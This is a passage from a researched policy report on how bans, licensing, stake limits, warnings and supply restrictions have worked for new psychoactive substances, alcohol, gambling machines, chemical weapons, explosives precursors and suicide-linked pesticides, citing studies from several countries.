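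For existing users, the harm from substitutes cancelled out the harm prevented, so under the economists' test there was no benefit to weigh against any other drawbacks. The damage depended on heroin being easy to get. If officials had expanded treatment before the old tablet disappeared, more users might have had an alternative, though neither study tested that.

### Blanket bans and a licence nobody could get

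Drug makers can also create substitutes by changing a banned substance just enough to escape the law. From the early 2000s, shops in several countries sold "legal highs" (officially, new psychoactive substances) that imitated cannabis, ecstasy or cocaine. By 2013, New Zealand had 200 to 300 of them on sale in a legal grey area. Classifying a single drug could take up to two years, so governments that banned drugs one at a time could not keep up.

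Ireland responded with a blanket ban in 2010, and the United Kingdom did the same in 2016. The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act made it illegal to produce or supply almost any substance that affects the mind, unless the law exempted it. Possession remained lawful outside prisons. New Zealand chose a licensing law in 2013, which also made new psychoactive products illegal by default but let a maker sell one after proving that it carried no more than a low risk of harm.

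The UK law quickly ended open sales. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018), the interior ministry's own evaluation, identified 332 shops that had stopped selling the substances. Of 104 UK websites that had sold them, only three stayed active after the ban and were still trading in August 2017, although 17 others had announced a move elsewhere in the EU. Much of this took little enforcement, because many sellers closed before the law took effect.

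| Measure | Before the UK ban | After |
|---|---|---|
| Used a new psychoactive substance in the past year, ages 16–59 (England and Wales) | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| The same, ages 16–24 | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Users who last got it from a shop | 25% | 13% |
| Users who last got it from a stranger | 2% | 8% |
| Scottish prisoners who had used one in prison | 11% | 18% |

Use of new substances fell mainly among adults who also took other illegal drugs, from 7.7 percent before the ban to 4.2 percent the year after. Among adults who took no other illegal drug, it stayed at 0.1 percent. Home Office researchers inferred that higher prices and scarcity, rather than respect for the law, had caused the fall. Crew, a Scottish drugs service, reported that the price of synthetic cannabis had risen from £7 to £12 a gram over three years, and that of stimulants from £10 to £30.

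Several other steps in the chain also occurred. Street dealers who already sold heroin and crack added the new drugs to their stock. Clear, unlabelled bags replaced branded packets, so buyers knew less about what they were taking. Researchers who bought synthetic cannabis in Manchester found samples up to 700 times stronger than those the shops had sold, although its strength was also increasing internationally. New substances also kept appearing, with eight newly identified in the UK in the year before the ban and eight in the year it took effect.

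The ban covered the whole country, so the Home Office had no unaffected region for comparison. Other measures could also explain some of the drop in use of the banned drugs, since police had closed most of Scotland's specialist shops in late 2015 and the government moved many synthetic cannabis drugs under a stricter law in December 2016. But overall drug use did not fall over the same period, so the Act probably caused much of the drop.

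The evidence on substitutes is weaker. Use of no other drug rose significantly in the first year. But 6.6 percent of adults used cannabis and only 0.7 percent used the new substances, so a survey could easily miss people switching from the new substances to cannabis. Drug workers did report clients returning to cannabis, heroin and other older drugs. Deaths involving the new substances fell in England and Wales and rose significantly in Scotland.

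Transform, a British charity that campaigns for legal regulation of drugs, called the official findings an admission of extensive failure. Transform's *Psychoactive substances act* (2018) stresses that the trade had moved to street dealers and that use had not fallen among children or homeless people. The claim about children matches the survey data, but the evidence on homeless people is mixed. In a small Exeter survey of homeless or recently homeless users, the share who took the drugs regularly fell from 61 to 25 percent within seven months, while in another survey drug workers in about half the areas covered saw no change. The critics' case is strongest on prisons, where the ban applied even to possession and use stayed high or grew.

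New Zealand's licensing system might have shown whether a legal route would do better, but it was never fully tested. When the law began in July 2013, the authority gave some products interim approval and shops sold them lawfully. Public concern about their safety continued, and campaigners marched against testing drugs on animals. In May 2014 parliament cancelled every interim approval. It also barred the expert committee from using animal tests as evidence that a product was safe, though the committee could still use them to reject one.

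With no accepted alternative to animal tests, no maker could prove that a product was low-risk, so the rule about evidence turned the licensing law into a ban. The New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2013* (2018) reports that, as of December 2018, the authority had approved no products and received no applications to make, wholesale or retail one.

Its results also looked like those of a ban. By November 2014, six months after the recall, researchers had noticed fewer medical emergencies from synthetic cannabis. Over the next few years an illegal market grew. Police and customs made 501 seizures of synthetic cannabis products in 2017, up from 105 in part of 2014, although the weight seized went up and down. Convictions rose from seven in 2013 to 172 in 2017, and 99 of the 172 people convicted in 2017 were Māori. At the time of the review, the coroner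 was investigating 40 to 45 deaths provisionally linked to these substances.

The Ministry of Health concluded that the Act had not protected health. It said the Act could not work as intended while the rule on animal tests stood, but advised changing the Act only as part of a wider reform of drug law. The Ministry had no evidence on how a working licensing system would perform, because the legal market that opened in 2013 lasted less than a year and its products had interim approval without proof of low risk.

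### The case for drug bans

Critics of drug bans can point to dealers, prisoners and overdoses. The people a ban helps are harder to identify, because many of them never took the drug or never suffered from someone else's drinking. Defenders argue that a fair account has to include them.

After federal Prohibition ended in 1933, states and counties could choose whether to allow alcohol. *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2017) followed counties from 1933 to 1939 and linked repeal to a 4.0 percent increase in infant mortality in those that chose to allow it. Comparing each county with its own past removes lasting differences between places, but counties that allowed alcohol may have been changing in other ways. *The longevity of dry laws* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2025) reports a smaller but longer-lasting effect. It found that children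 born in counties under Prohibition lived on average 0.17 years (about two months) longer in old age, which it attributes to less exposure to alcohol before birth.

Harm to unborn children weakens the case for disclosure in particular, because they cannot act on a warning label. It does not prove that a ban was necessary, since a heavy tax would also have reduced drinking. Becker and colleagues, whose model favours legal sale with a tax, would expect a tax to achieve this with less crime than a ban.

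Defenders of bans can answer that the model leaves out the ability of legal sellers to advertise and lobby for lower taxes, which illegal sellers lack. Blocker describes how brewers and distillers, afraid that Prohibition might return, spent the years after 1933 associating alcohol with glamour and domestic life, and argues that this laid the foundation for the rise in drinking in the 1960s and 1970s. If legal sale creates new demand and political pressure to keep the price low, a tax will reduce use by less than the model predicts.

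The argument for a ban is stronger when the drug has little lawful value. Larkin (2023), in *Twenty-First Century Illicit Drugs and Their Discontents*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, makes this case about methamphetamine, which has few legitimate uses and can permanently damage or kill its users. Banning it destroys much less of value than banning beer did. But low lawful value reduces only one of the harms of a ban. Users can still switch to something worse, and people are no easier to deter. When New Zealand's parliament was considering longer sentences for selling unapproved products, the Ministry of Health advised that neither domestic nor international evidence showed that higher penalties reduce offending.

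A ban's drawbacks also depend on its scope. Most of the UK's gains came from closing shops, without making it a crime for ordinary users to possess the drugs. Blocker thinks that a milder Prohibition, perhaps with legal beer and light wine, might have satisfied the demand for jobs and tax revenue in 1933 while still controlling the most dangerous forms of alcohol. *What Are the Policy Lessons of National Alcohol Prohibition*, which the temperance organisation Movendi has summarised, concludes that later partial bans on alcohol brought substantial health benefits at an acceptable social cost, with little enforcement.

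## Gambling machines: removal, limits and warnings

Gambling machines are easier to regulate than drugs. Slot machines are large and stand in public places, where inspectors can see them. Regulators can also change how much money a machine accepts or how much a player may bet. Governments have removed machines, limited them and put warnings on their screens, and researchers have measured the results of all three.

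### How Norway removed its slot machines

In 2001 Norway had about 19,000 slot machines, run by more than 100 private companies in places such as shopping centres, grocery stores and bus stations. Players staked 8.6 billion kroner on them that year and 27.8 billion in 2005, according to *Changes in Norwegian gambling habits*, a study by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. Treatment services were seeing more people with gambling problems, and the government decided to give Norsk Tipping, the state-owned gambling company, a monopoly on machines. The private companies sued, and the case went through all three levels of the Norwegian courts.

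In the meantime the government took the smaller step of banning machines from accepting banknotes. From 1 July 2006 players had to use coins. Stakes fell to 23.2 billion kroner that year, although the rule covered only half of it. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* reports that, in Hansen and Rossow's survey of about 60,000 teenagers, they played the machines 20 percent less often after the change, and the proportion with a gambling problem fell by 20 percent. The same review describes an Australian trial in which machines that refused notes above $20 made no difference, perhaps because players could still feed in one $20 note after another.

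The Supreme Court ruled for the government, and the machines were removed at the end of June 2007. Norway then had a complete ban for about a year and a half. From 2009 the state monopoly, Norsk Tipping, installed new terminals, about a fifth as many as before, all connected to a central server. Players must use a personal card, which lets the server stop anyone who reaches a fixed loss limit. They can also set lower limits or bar themselves from playing.

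*Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021) tracked the change through telephone surveys of 28,251 people between 2005 and 2018. Each June and December, interviewers asked roughly 1,000 people which games they had played in the past year.

| Gambled in the past year | 2005–2007 | 2008–2013 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On any game | 82.1% | 76.3% | 72.7% |
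| On slot machines or the new terminals | 18.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| In bingo halls | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| On foreign websites | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| On online slots, bingo and similar games | 0.7% | 1.6% | 5.6% |

After the removal, participation in machine gambling fell by 17.2 percentage points, while bingo halls and foreign websites each gained only 0.6 points. That suggests very little substitution, but the surveys counted players rather than the money they spent. More than 90 percent of machine players also gambled on something else, so those who spent more on their other games would not appear in the table as new players.

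Revenue figures fill some of this gap. Norwegians lost 11.7 billion kroner on all gambling in 2005, 45 percent of it on slot machines, and 7.9 billion in 2008. The machine losses of about 5.3 billion kroner were gone by then, but total losses had fallen by only 3.8 billion. Losses on other games had therefore risen by about 1.5 billion, a little over a quarter of what the machines had taken. Some of that rise might have happened even if the machines had stayed. But Norway's official figures for stakes leave out foreign websites, and if the revenue figures do too, more money moved to other gambling than they show.

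The surveys also have no control group, such as a similar population that kept its machines, so they cannot show how much Norwegians would have gambled without the reform. Gambling became less common in Sweden and Denmark over roughly the same years, though it rose in Finland and Iceland for part of the period. A wider trend could explain some of the fall in total gambling in Norway, although that fall was steepest between 2005 and 2007, while Sweden's was more gradual. It could not explain the collapse in machine play. Response rates were also low. In June 2010, only about 10 percent of the people interviewers tried to reach took part.

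### Did problem gamblers benefit?

Calls to Norway's gambling helpline fell from 2,100 in 2005 to 657 in 2008, a much larger drop than the one in revenue. The best evidence on individuals comes from *Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers* (2009), which followed 1,293 adults who had played electronic gaming machines (EGMs), questioning them a couple of months before the removal and again four months after it. After the removal, these adults, including the most active players, gambled less often and had fewer gambling problems. They also played other games less, and there was no sign of an illegal market in machines.

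This panel tracked changes in the same people, unlike a series of separate surveys. But it too lacked a control group, and any sample of machine players will include some who were about to stop anyway. Four months is also a short time for players to find a replacement.

SINTEF's evidence is less favourable. Its population surveys found that 0.7 percent of Norwegians were problem gamblers in 2007, before the removal, and 0.8 percent a year after it. Because this group was so small, only a halving or doubling would have been statistically detectable, and the surveys do not rule out a useful improvement. In 2009 SINTEF interviewed 22 former machine players with past or present gambling problems, recruited through newspaper advertisements. Five had stopped before the ban, nine had stopped or cut down considerably because of it, and eight gambled as much as before or more, on online slots, bingo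 machines, bingo or internet poker.

Some of those who cut down told SINTEF that they could now move around in public without being tempted to play. This may explain why Norway saw less substitution than the United States did after OxyContin's reformulation. Many people played because they passed a machine while buying groceries, and going to a bingo hall or using a foreign website took more effort. The temptation also affects estimates of how much players lost from the ban. Becker and colleagues' model values each dose of a drug at the price the user pays, but some gamblers would rather not have had the chance to play. More than half of the 35 people in SINTEF's questionnaire study who had played the machines at least once a week were pleased that the machines were gone.

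The advantage shrank when gambling moved to phones. Engebø and colleagues report that the share of Norwegian gamblers who used a mobile phone to gamble rose from 17.0 percent in 2015 to 48.7 percent in 2019. The share of people with moderate or serious gambling problems fell from 5.5 percent in 2005 to 3.0 percent in 2013, then rose to 4.5 percent by 2019. The surveys used somewhat different methods, so the exact changes are uncertain.

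### Fewer machines or smaller stakes

South Australia removed 2,168 of its gambling machines, with each venue giving up a number in proportion to its size. *Using the Synthetic Control Method* (Žofčák and Šíma, 2024) describes a survey of 400 people in which only 7.5 percent had changed how they gambled, most of them by playing less. *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling* (McAuliffe, Edson and colleagues, 2021) reports that revenue from the machines rose. If some machines stand idle for much of the day, a venue can lose a few without turning any players away.

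A partial cut can also push operators towards more addictive machines. Italy reduced its ordinary machines by 35 percent between 2016 and 2019, but the number of more addictive video lottery terminals rose by 7 percent, according to *Addressing gambling harms by reducing the supply of electronic gambling machines*.

Finland reduced the number of gambling machines and also limited how much players could lose. Its machines stood in ordinary shops. *Gambling among 16-year-olds and associated covariates* (Spångberg and Svensson, 2020) found that in 2015, 19.6 percent of Finnish 16-year-olds had played slots in the past year, compared with 1.4 percent in Norway. From 2020 the state monopoly, Veikkaus, reduced the number of machines by 43 percent. It required players to identify themselves from 2021 and introduced compulsory loss limits on all machines in September of that year.

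*Availability restrictions and mandatory precommitment in land-based gambling* (Marionneau, Selin and colleagues, 2024) analysed Veikkaus's weekly sales, indexed to 100 in early 2019. Mandatory identification on machines outside casinos and arcades was associated with a drop of 9.3 points in total gambling revenue, and compulsory loss limits with a further 9.2. Veikkaus's online games did not make up for the lost machine sales in the long term. The reforms overlapped with pandemic closures, which makes it hard to separate their effects. The data covered only Veikkaus, so they could not show whether players moved to foreign websites.

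Britain kept its machines but cut the stake. Betting shops had machines known as fixed-odds betting terminals (officially, category B2), on which a player could bet up to £100 at a time. In April 2019 the government lowered the maximum to £2. The Gambling Commission's *Industry Statistics* (2020) show what happened in the following year:

- Revenue from B2 machines (the money players lost on them) fell by 99.0 percent, from about £1.2 billion to £12.1 million.
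- Revenue from B3 machines, which were already in the same shops, rose by £435 million, or 39.5 percent.
- Revenue from all gaming machines fell by £719 million, or 25.6 percent.
- Online revenue rose by £426 million, or 8.1 percent.

The stake limit was close to a ban on the old game, and players replaced about a third of their B2 losses with losses on B3 machines. If all the online growth also came from former B2 players, they replaced 72 percent. The government expected the same proportion before the cut, estimating that £1.3 billion of the £1.8 billion lost each year would move to other gambling, The Independent reported. But nobody has shown that the online growth came from B2 players. Even Velvet Glove, Iron Fist (2022), a blog critical of the policy, concedes that cause and effect are hard to establish in a changing market. Losses on all gambling except lotteries fell by 4.5 percent,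 partly because of pandemic closures in the last 11 days of the year.

From April 2015, an earlier and milder British rule required anyone betting more than £50 at a time to use a loyalty card or pay at the counter. Research described in GambleAware's *FOBT £50 regulation analysis* found that this had not necessarily reduced harm.

Local bans in the Czech Republic allow a stricter test, though on a different outcome, crime. Czech municipalities have been able to ban gambling venues since 2017, and crime is a common reason for doing so. Žofčák and Šíma compared four towns that had removed all their machines and gaming tables by early 2017 with eleven that kept theirs. For each of the four, they built a "synthetic" town, a weighted average of the eleven, choosing the weights so that its crime rate matched the real town's as closely as possible before the ban. Any gap after the ban would be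 the estimated effect, but crime in the real and synthetic towns followed roughly the same path, so they detected no effect.

This method supplies the comparison that the Norwegian surveys lack, but it could easily have missed a modest effect. Researchers check such results by treating each comparison town as if it had also banned gambling and counting how many show a gap as large. With eleven comparison towns, even the most striking result could arise by chance one time in twelve, which does not meet the usual standard of one in twenty. The four towns with bans had between 11,000 and 31,000 residents, so gamblers could probably travel to play elsewhere. Crime is also an indirect measure of harm, because gamblers often steal from relatives who never tell the police. An earlier study in Illinois, where only some municipalities banned gambling, found that access to gambling raised property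 and violent crime.

### Warnings and displayed odds

Many gambling machines and websites interrupt play with a message, such as a reminder of how long the player has been playing or a statement that the next spin does not depend on the last.

Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions*, combined 18 studies of these messages. They measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. The effect on behaviour, such as the amount bet, was 0.505 (95 percent confidence interval 0.256 to 0.746), and the effect on thinking, such as what players remembered, was 0.413. By convention these are moderate effects. They varied widely between studies, and the evidence covers only the short term.

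McAuliffe and colleagues were more doubtful after reviewing 86 studies of safer gambling tools. Of the 41 on pop-up messages, 20 found a benefit, 14 had mixed results and 7 found none. Estimates of the share of positive findings that would replicate ranged from 60 to 79 percent, with wide margins of error. Before 2019, researchers had not registered any of the studies in advance, which made it easier to publish only favourable results. The gambling industry had directly funded about a quarter of the articles.

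Many players think a gambling machine's advertised return is the share of their money that they will still have when they leave. A machine that advertises a 90 percent return pays back an average of £90 of the first £100 bet. But most players bet their winnings again, which leaves them with an average of £81 after the second round and £35 after the tenth. Beresford and Blaszczynski tried to correct this misunderstanding with an infographic, a short story and a brochure in a trial of 112 people. McAuliffe and colleagues report that none of the three improved understanding compared with the sign already required in South Australia.

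Of 24 studies on information of this kind, 8 found a benefit, 10 had mixed results and 6 found no benefit or an adverse effect. One study that found a benefit replaced the percentage return on scratch cards with a rating out of five stars. Participants used the rating to choose better cards, even though they understood the percentage no better. In another experiment, a blackjack program that recommended the best move led players to follow good strategy more often but also made them more willing to place risky bets.

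In the trial that McAuliffe and colleagues considered arguably the best designed, researchers randomly chose some of 4,328 Finnish online gamblers to see a prompt suggesting that they set a voluntary limit on their deposits. Many more of the prompted gamblers set a limit, but over the next 90 days they lost as much money, gambled on as many days and deposited as much as those who saw no prompt. Gamblers can choose a limit too high to matter, or take their money to another website. Both are harder under a state monopoly with compulsory cards, as in Norway.

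### Why licensed gambling is hard to tighten

An effective limit reduces the industry's revenue, because a few heavy losers supply much of it. Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, estimated in 2010 that problem gamblers accounted for 40 percent of losses on gaming machines, according to *Attitudes towards community gambling venues and support for regulatory reform*. A loss limit that halved their losses would cut machine revenue by 20 percent, even if nobody else played less. Online revenue can be just as concentrated. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* calculated that the top 1 percent of customers in Britain, who each bet more than £70,000 in a year, provided 37.4 percent of operators' revenue.

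When people gamble less, a government that taxes gambling loses income, as do the venues. The government therefore has a reason to prefer measures that barely reduce its revenue, which tend to have little effect on gambling. Norway faced less of a conflict because private companies ran the machines and the reform gave their market to the state's own company.

In 2022, the Australian state of Tasmania promised a compulsory card for gaming machines, on the advice of its gambling regulator. Players would have had to set a loss limit of up to A$100 a day or A$5,000 a year, according to AAP's *Shelving of poker machine reforms 'sickening'*. The government delayed the card until 2025, then deferred it indefinitely in November 2024. Ministers cited the "complexities and costs" of a card system, according to Pulse Tasmania's *Tasmanian Government defers nation leading pre commitment gaming card*.

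In January 2026 Tasmania announced a different package, which included facial recognition and limits on cash withdrawals at venues. The cap on machine numbers will also fall, but only as venues give up licences. Focus Gaming News' *Tasmania confirms new rules for gaming machines* reported that Deloitte had found the card would have reduced harm the most, though it might have hurt the hospitality trade. Tasmanians lose about A$200 million a year on the machines.

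Critics accused the government of giving in to the gambling lobby. A card system does have real costs, so the record does not prove that tax revenue or lobbying decided the matter. But the government abandoned a measure that its own regulator had designed and its consultants had rated the most protective. A small number of venue owners had the most to lose from the card and knew what it would cost them, while the benefits would have gone to gamblers and their families, who are harder to organise.

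Strong political pressure can make a government reverse its retreat from a gambling limit. The British government also tried to delay its £2 stake limit, relying on a report that the industry had commissioned, according to CARE (2019), a Christian campaign group. The responsible minister, Tracey Crouch, resigned in protest, members of several parties objected, and the government restored the April 2019 start date.

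Britain has since applied the same approach to online slots. The maximum bet has been £5 since 9 April 2025, and £2 for adults aged 18 to 24 since 21 May 2025 (Amusement Network, *UK Gambling Commission Releases Latest Operator Behaviour Data to December 2025*). Since 31 October 2025, a separate rule has required online operators to have customers set a financial limit before their first deposit (Lottery Daily, *UKGC adds new LCCP rules for consumer controls & fund protections*, 2025). From 30 June 2027, gaming machines in Britain will also have to meet a technical standard on limit setting, which the Gambling Commission (2026) published in September. The stake caps apply to every player on every licensed site, but if customers can choose their own deposit limits, the Finnish trial gives little reason to expect those limits to reduce losses.

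## Chemicals: weapons, explosives ingredients and pesticides

Norway could remove slot machines from grocery shops because they have only one use, but many dangerous chemicals have several. Chlorine purifies drinking water and was also a weapon in the First World War. Governments have therefore seldom banned a dual-use chemical altogether. Instead they have banned particular uses, limited who may buy the chemical, or withdrawn one product and left its competitors on sale.

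### A treaty that bans a purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons. To avoid outlawing the chemical industry, its drafters defined these weapons by purpose, a rule known as the general purpose criterion. A toxic chemical, or an ingredient for making one, is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical attack and law enforcement.

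The test of type and quantity matters because people can lie about their intentions. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, guidance from India's treaty authority, describes it as protection against abuse of the intent test. An inspector can't see what a factory manager is planning, but can compare the contents of a warehouse with the factory's orders. A waterworks may hold tonnes of chlorine, but The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains that the same gas is a chemical weapon if someone releases it in war, terrorism or any other deliberate act to harm or kill. In the terms Schwab and colleagues apply to AI, this is a use ban, except that the offence begins with development and stockpiling, before any release.

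The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Under the treaty annex, reprinted by the Parliament of Canada, these "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", so an unlisted chemical can still be one. The lists determine how closely inspectors monitor each chemical. The criteria for listing weigh a chemical's danger against its commercial importance, according to the *Science For Diplomats Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and *Guide to Schedules* (2018) from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty.

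| List | What it covers | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemicals that states developed as weapons, and close relatives, with little or no peaceful use | Small-scale production for research, medicine or protection only; trade only between members |
| Schedule 2 | Risky chemicals that industry does not make in large commercial quantities | Yearly declarations and inspections; no trade with non-members |
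| Schedule 3 | Risky chemicals that industry may make in large commercial quantities | Lighter declarations and inspections; non-members must certify the end use |
| Unlisted | Everything else, including chlorine | The ban on hostile purposes; some large chemical plants also file declarations |

Firms report the chemicals they make, use and trade to a national authority, which sends yearly declarations to the OPCW. *CWC Global Chemical Industry Compliance Programme* (2006), a handbook for companies, covers the records they should keep and the staff they should train. OPCW inspectors visit a selection of the declared plants and check that the paperwork matches the equipment and stock. A member that suspects cheating can demand a "challenge" inspection anywhere in another member state, and the accused state cannot refuse. No member used this power in the convention's first 25 years.

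OPCW (2023) announced that by 7 July 2023 members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. The United States finished last, eleven years after the final deadline. The treaty has 193 members, and only four countries remain outside it. The ban succeeded partly because it eliminated little of value. Schedule 1 agents have almost no peaceful use, and makers of other chemicals could keep selling them if they accepted paperwork and inspections.

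However, the total covers only weapons that governments admitted to having. The news site SpaceWar noted that some states probably keep secret reserves, and Syria's declaration left much out. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. International investigators later found that Syrian government forces had used chlorine in several attacks, and sarin in 2017. Russia vetoed a renewal of the investigators' mandate that year. In response, the convention's members gave the OPCW itself the power to name those responsible, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Neither step stopped the Syrian government, which had a powerful ally and was fighting for survival.

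Chlorine also shows the limit of inspections. The OPCW's inspectors do not track it, because too many factories need it. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* suggests that members use reporting requirements, codes of practice and export controls for unlisted chemicals such as chlorine. These lighter rules are aimed mainly at keeping such chemicals from armed groups, and they do little to restrain a state that owns the factory.

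In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its whole declared stockpile of chemical weapons. In March 2018 a nerve agent from the Novichok group, which Soviet scientists had developed, poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after coming into contact with the agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

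Before 2019, no Novichok agent was on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, but using one to poison people was already illegal under the general purpose criterion. Members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 that year, the first change they had made to the lists. In 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that the new entries did not cover. Lists of substances fall behind chemists, as governments found when they tried to ban legal highs one at a time. A ban on a purpose avoids this problem because it covers substances that nobody has invented yet, but the convention still needs lists so that inspectors have something specific to look for.

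### Ingredients that anyone can buy

The convention deals mostly with governments and factories, but home-made bombs are often made from products that many people buy in shops or online for cleaning, gardening or swimming pools. A government can ban sales of these products to the public, license buyers, let anyone buy but record each buyer's identity in a register, or rely on shops to report suspicious purchases to the police.

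These tools stop different people. A ban stops everyone without a business from buying, including gardeners. Under licensing, gardeners can buy after a check, which somebody has to carry out. A register turns nobody away, but it may deter a buyer who fears being traced, and it helps detectives afterwards. It does little against someone who expects to die in the attack. Voluntary checks cost least but depend on a shop assistant noticing something strange.

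In a 2018 report, a committee of the US National Academies compared ways to control explosive precursors, the chemicals used to make explosives. It concluded that new efforts should focus on retail sales, especially online, because existing American rules concentrated on industry. It recommended better guidance for retailers and a more rigorous analysis of the costs and benefits of each mandatory measure, but did not choose among a ban, licences and registers. One of the industrial rules, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, required security plans at high-risk chemical plants until Congress let the law behind it expire in July 2023.

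The European Union's first rules, adopted in 2013, barred the public from buying certain explosives precursors above set concentrations, but each member state could replace the ban with a licence or, for a few of the chemicals, a register. A European Commission review found that less of the restricted material was on the market, partly because some shops had stopped selling it, and that sellers were reporting more suspicious purchases. It also found that differences between countries left gaps and confused firms that sold across borders.

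Regulation 2019/1148 replaced those rules from February 2021 and dropped the register. Members of the public may buy the restricted chemicals above the set strengths only with a licence, if their country issues them, and only up to a second, higher limit. The licensing authority must consider whether the applicant needs the product, whether a weaker one would do, how the applicant will store it, and any criminal record. Sellers and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours.

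The EU's ban inconveniences the public little because it covers only products above a certain strength. Weaker versions stay on sale and do most household jobs, but they are poor substitutes for an attacker. The weak point is the exemption for professionals. The man who bombed Oslo's government quarter in 2011 had set up a farm and bought fertiliser as a farmer. Under the 2019 regulation, sellers must ask business customers about their trade and how they intend to use the product, which makes such a cover story harder to maintain but doesn't rule it out.

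Neither the American committee nor the Commission could show how many attacks any of these rules had prevented. Bombings in rich countries are so rare that a fall from three a year to one might be chance, and a would-be bomber who cannot get the ingredients may use a vehicle or a knife instead. The Commission could measure supply and reports to the police, which are steps toward fewer attacks. The effect may last longer than it did when American officials closed the suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients, because a lone attacker has no established trade to find new sources, but nobody has tested this.

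### Pesticide bans in Sri Lanka and South Korea

Pesticides provide much better evidence, because countries have tried nearly every tool on the same products and officials record the deaths. The harm here is suicide. *Long-term effectiveness of banning highly hazardous pesticides on suicide mortality* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) attributes 14 to 20 percent of suicides worldwide to pesticide poisoning, mostly in farming regions where the products are easy to get. Many of these deaths follow a brief crisis. If nothing highly toxic is within reach, the crisis may pass or the person may survive an attempt, and most survivors recover. *Preventing suicide by restricting access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides (HHPs)* (Rubbo, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 5 percent of people who harm themselves go on to die by suicide.

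Sri Lanka had one of the world's highest suicide rates in the mid-1990s. After earlier pesticide bans, it phased out three more pesticides between 2008 and 2011 by cutting their import quotas by a third each year. Officials chose these three because hospital records linked them to three-quarters of fatal pesticide poisonings. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe, Chang and colleagues, 2017) used police records to compare what followed with a continuation of the trend from 2001 to 2010.

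| Suicides in Sri Lanka | Per 100,000 people, 2011 | Per 100,000 people, 2015 | Change | 2015 deaths compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By pesticide | 8.5 | 4.2 | −50% | 937 fewer |
| By all other methods | 9.9 | 10.1 | +2% | 394 more |
| All suicides | 18.3 | 14.3 | −21% | 495 fewer |

Deaths by other methods rose by 2 percent, but they had been falling before the ban, and in 2015 they were 23 percent higher than expected from that trend. The article's text puts the excess at 43 percent, or 645 deaths, which contradicts its table. Knipe and colleagues accept that some people switched methods. Their separately modelled estimate for all suicides allows for this and still shows 495 fewer deaths than expected, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 191 to 828. The net reduction was therefore a little over half the reduction in pesticide deaths. They had no comparison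 country, but better hospital care and falling unemployment would have produced a more gradual drop than the one they observed.

South Korea stopped new sales of a widely used weedkiller in November 2011 and banned it a year later, along with several insecticides. It acted mainly because of European decisions and worries about Parkinson's disease. Kim and colleagues found that pesticide suicides averaged 244 a month from 2004 until the ban and 81 a month in the twelve years after it, a fall of 67 percent. But these suicides were already falling before the ban, probably because fewer people lived and worked on farms. Allowing for that decline, Kim and colleagues estimate that the ban reduced pesticide suicides by 48 percent, preventing about 10,800 deaths. The confidence interval runs from a 5 percent increase to a 72 percent reduction, so the ban may have had no effect.

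The estimate is more robust than that interval suggests. When Kim and colleagues fitted the model only to the years before the ban and projected it forward, they estimated that the ban prevented about 11,500 deaths, with an interval that excluded zero. Another team, using a different method, estimated 8,353 up to 2019. But South Korea's total suicides barely changed, averaging 1,120 a month before the ban and 1,121 after it. People are unlikely to have simply switched methods. Although another method became much more common, its rise began in 2008, three years before the ban, and it was rare among people over 65, who made up more than half of those who died by pesticide. The ban probably prevented deaths in one group while suicides rose in another for other reasons.

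Across countries, the evidence that restricting a poison leads people to switch to other suicide methods is weak. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) compared 29 restrictions on pesticides, gases and medicines. If everyone had switched, each fall in suicides from the restricted poison would have come with an equal rise in suicides by other methods, giving a slope of −1. The estimated slope was −0.06 (interval −0.25 to 0.14), close to no relationship.

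Some cases don't fit the theory well. In Taiwan, pesticide suicides fell by 67 percent between 1987 and 2010. But *Effect of prohibiting the use of Paraquat on pesticide-associated mortality* points out that the number of farm workers fell by 66 percent over the same period and most of the bans came after the biggest drop. Suicides by other methods rose by 69 percent. In the Indian state of Kerala, pesticide suicides fell by almost half after local bans, while total suicides rose by 3 percent. Rubbo and colleagues reviewed nine studies from six Asian countries and found that pesticide suicides fell in all of them, by between 28 and 92 percent, but judged only one study to be at low risk of bias throughout.

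The effect of a ban depends on which products it removes and what people use instead. When Sri Lanka removed the most toxic insecticides in 1995, farmers switched to another that also proved deadly, and the government had to ban that one in 1998. Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues (2024), in *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka*, followed nearly 80,000 hospital patients and found that the proportion of pesticide patients who died fell by 67 percent after the 2008–2011 bans. Sri Lanka later restricted four much less toxic pesticides for other reasons, and the proportion who died then roughly doubled, though it stayed well below its original level. One plausible reason is that removing the less toxic products left people with more toxic ones.

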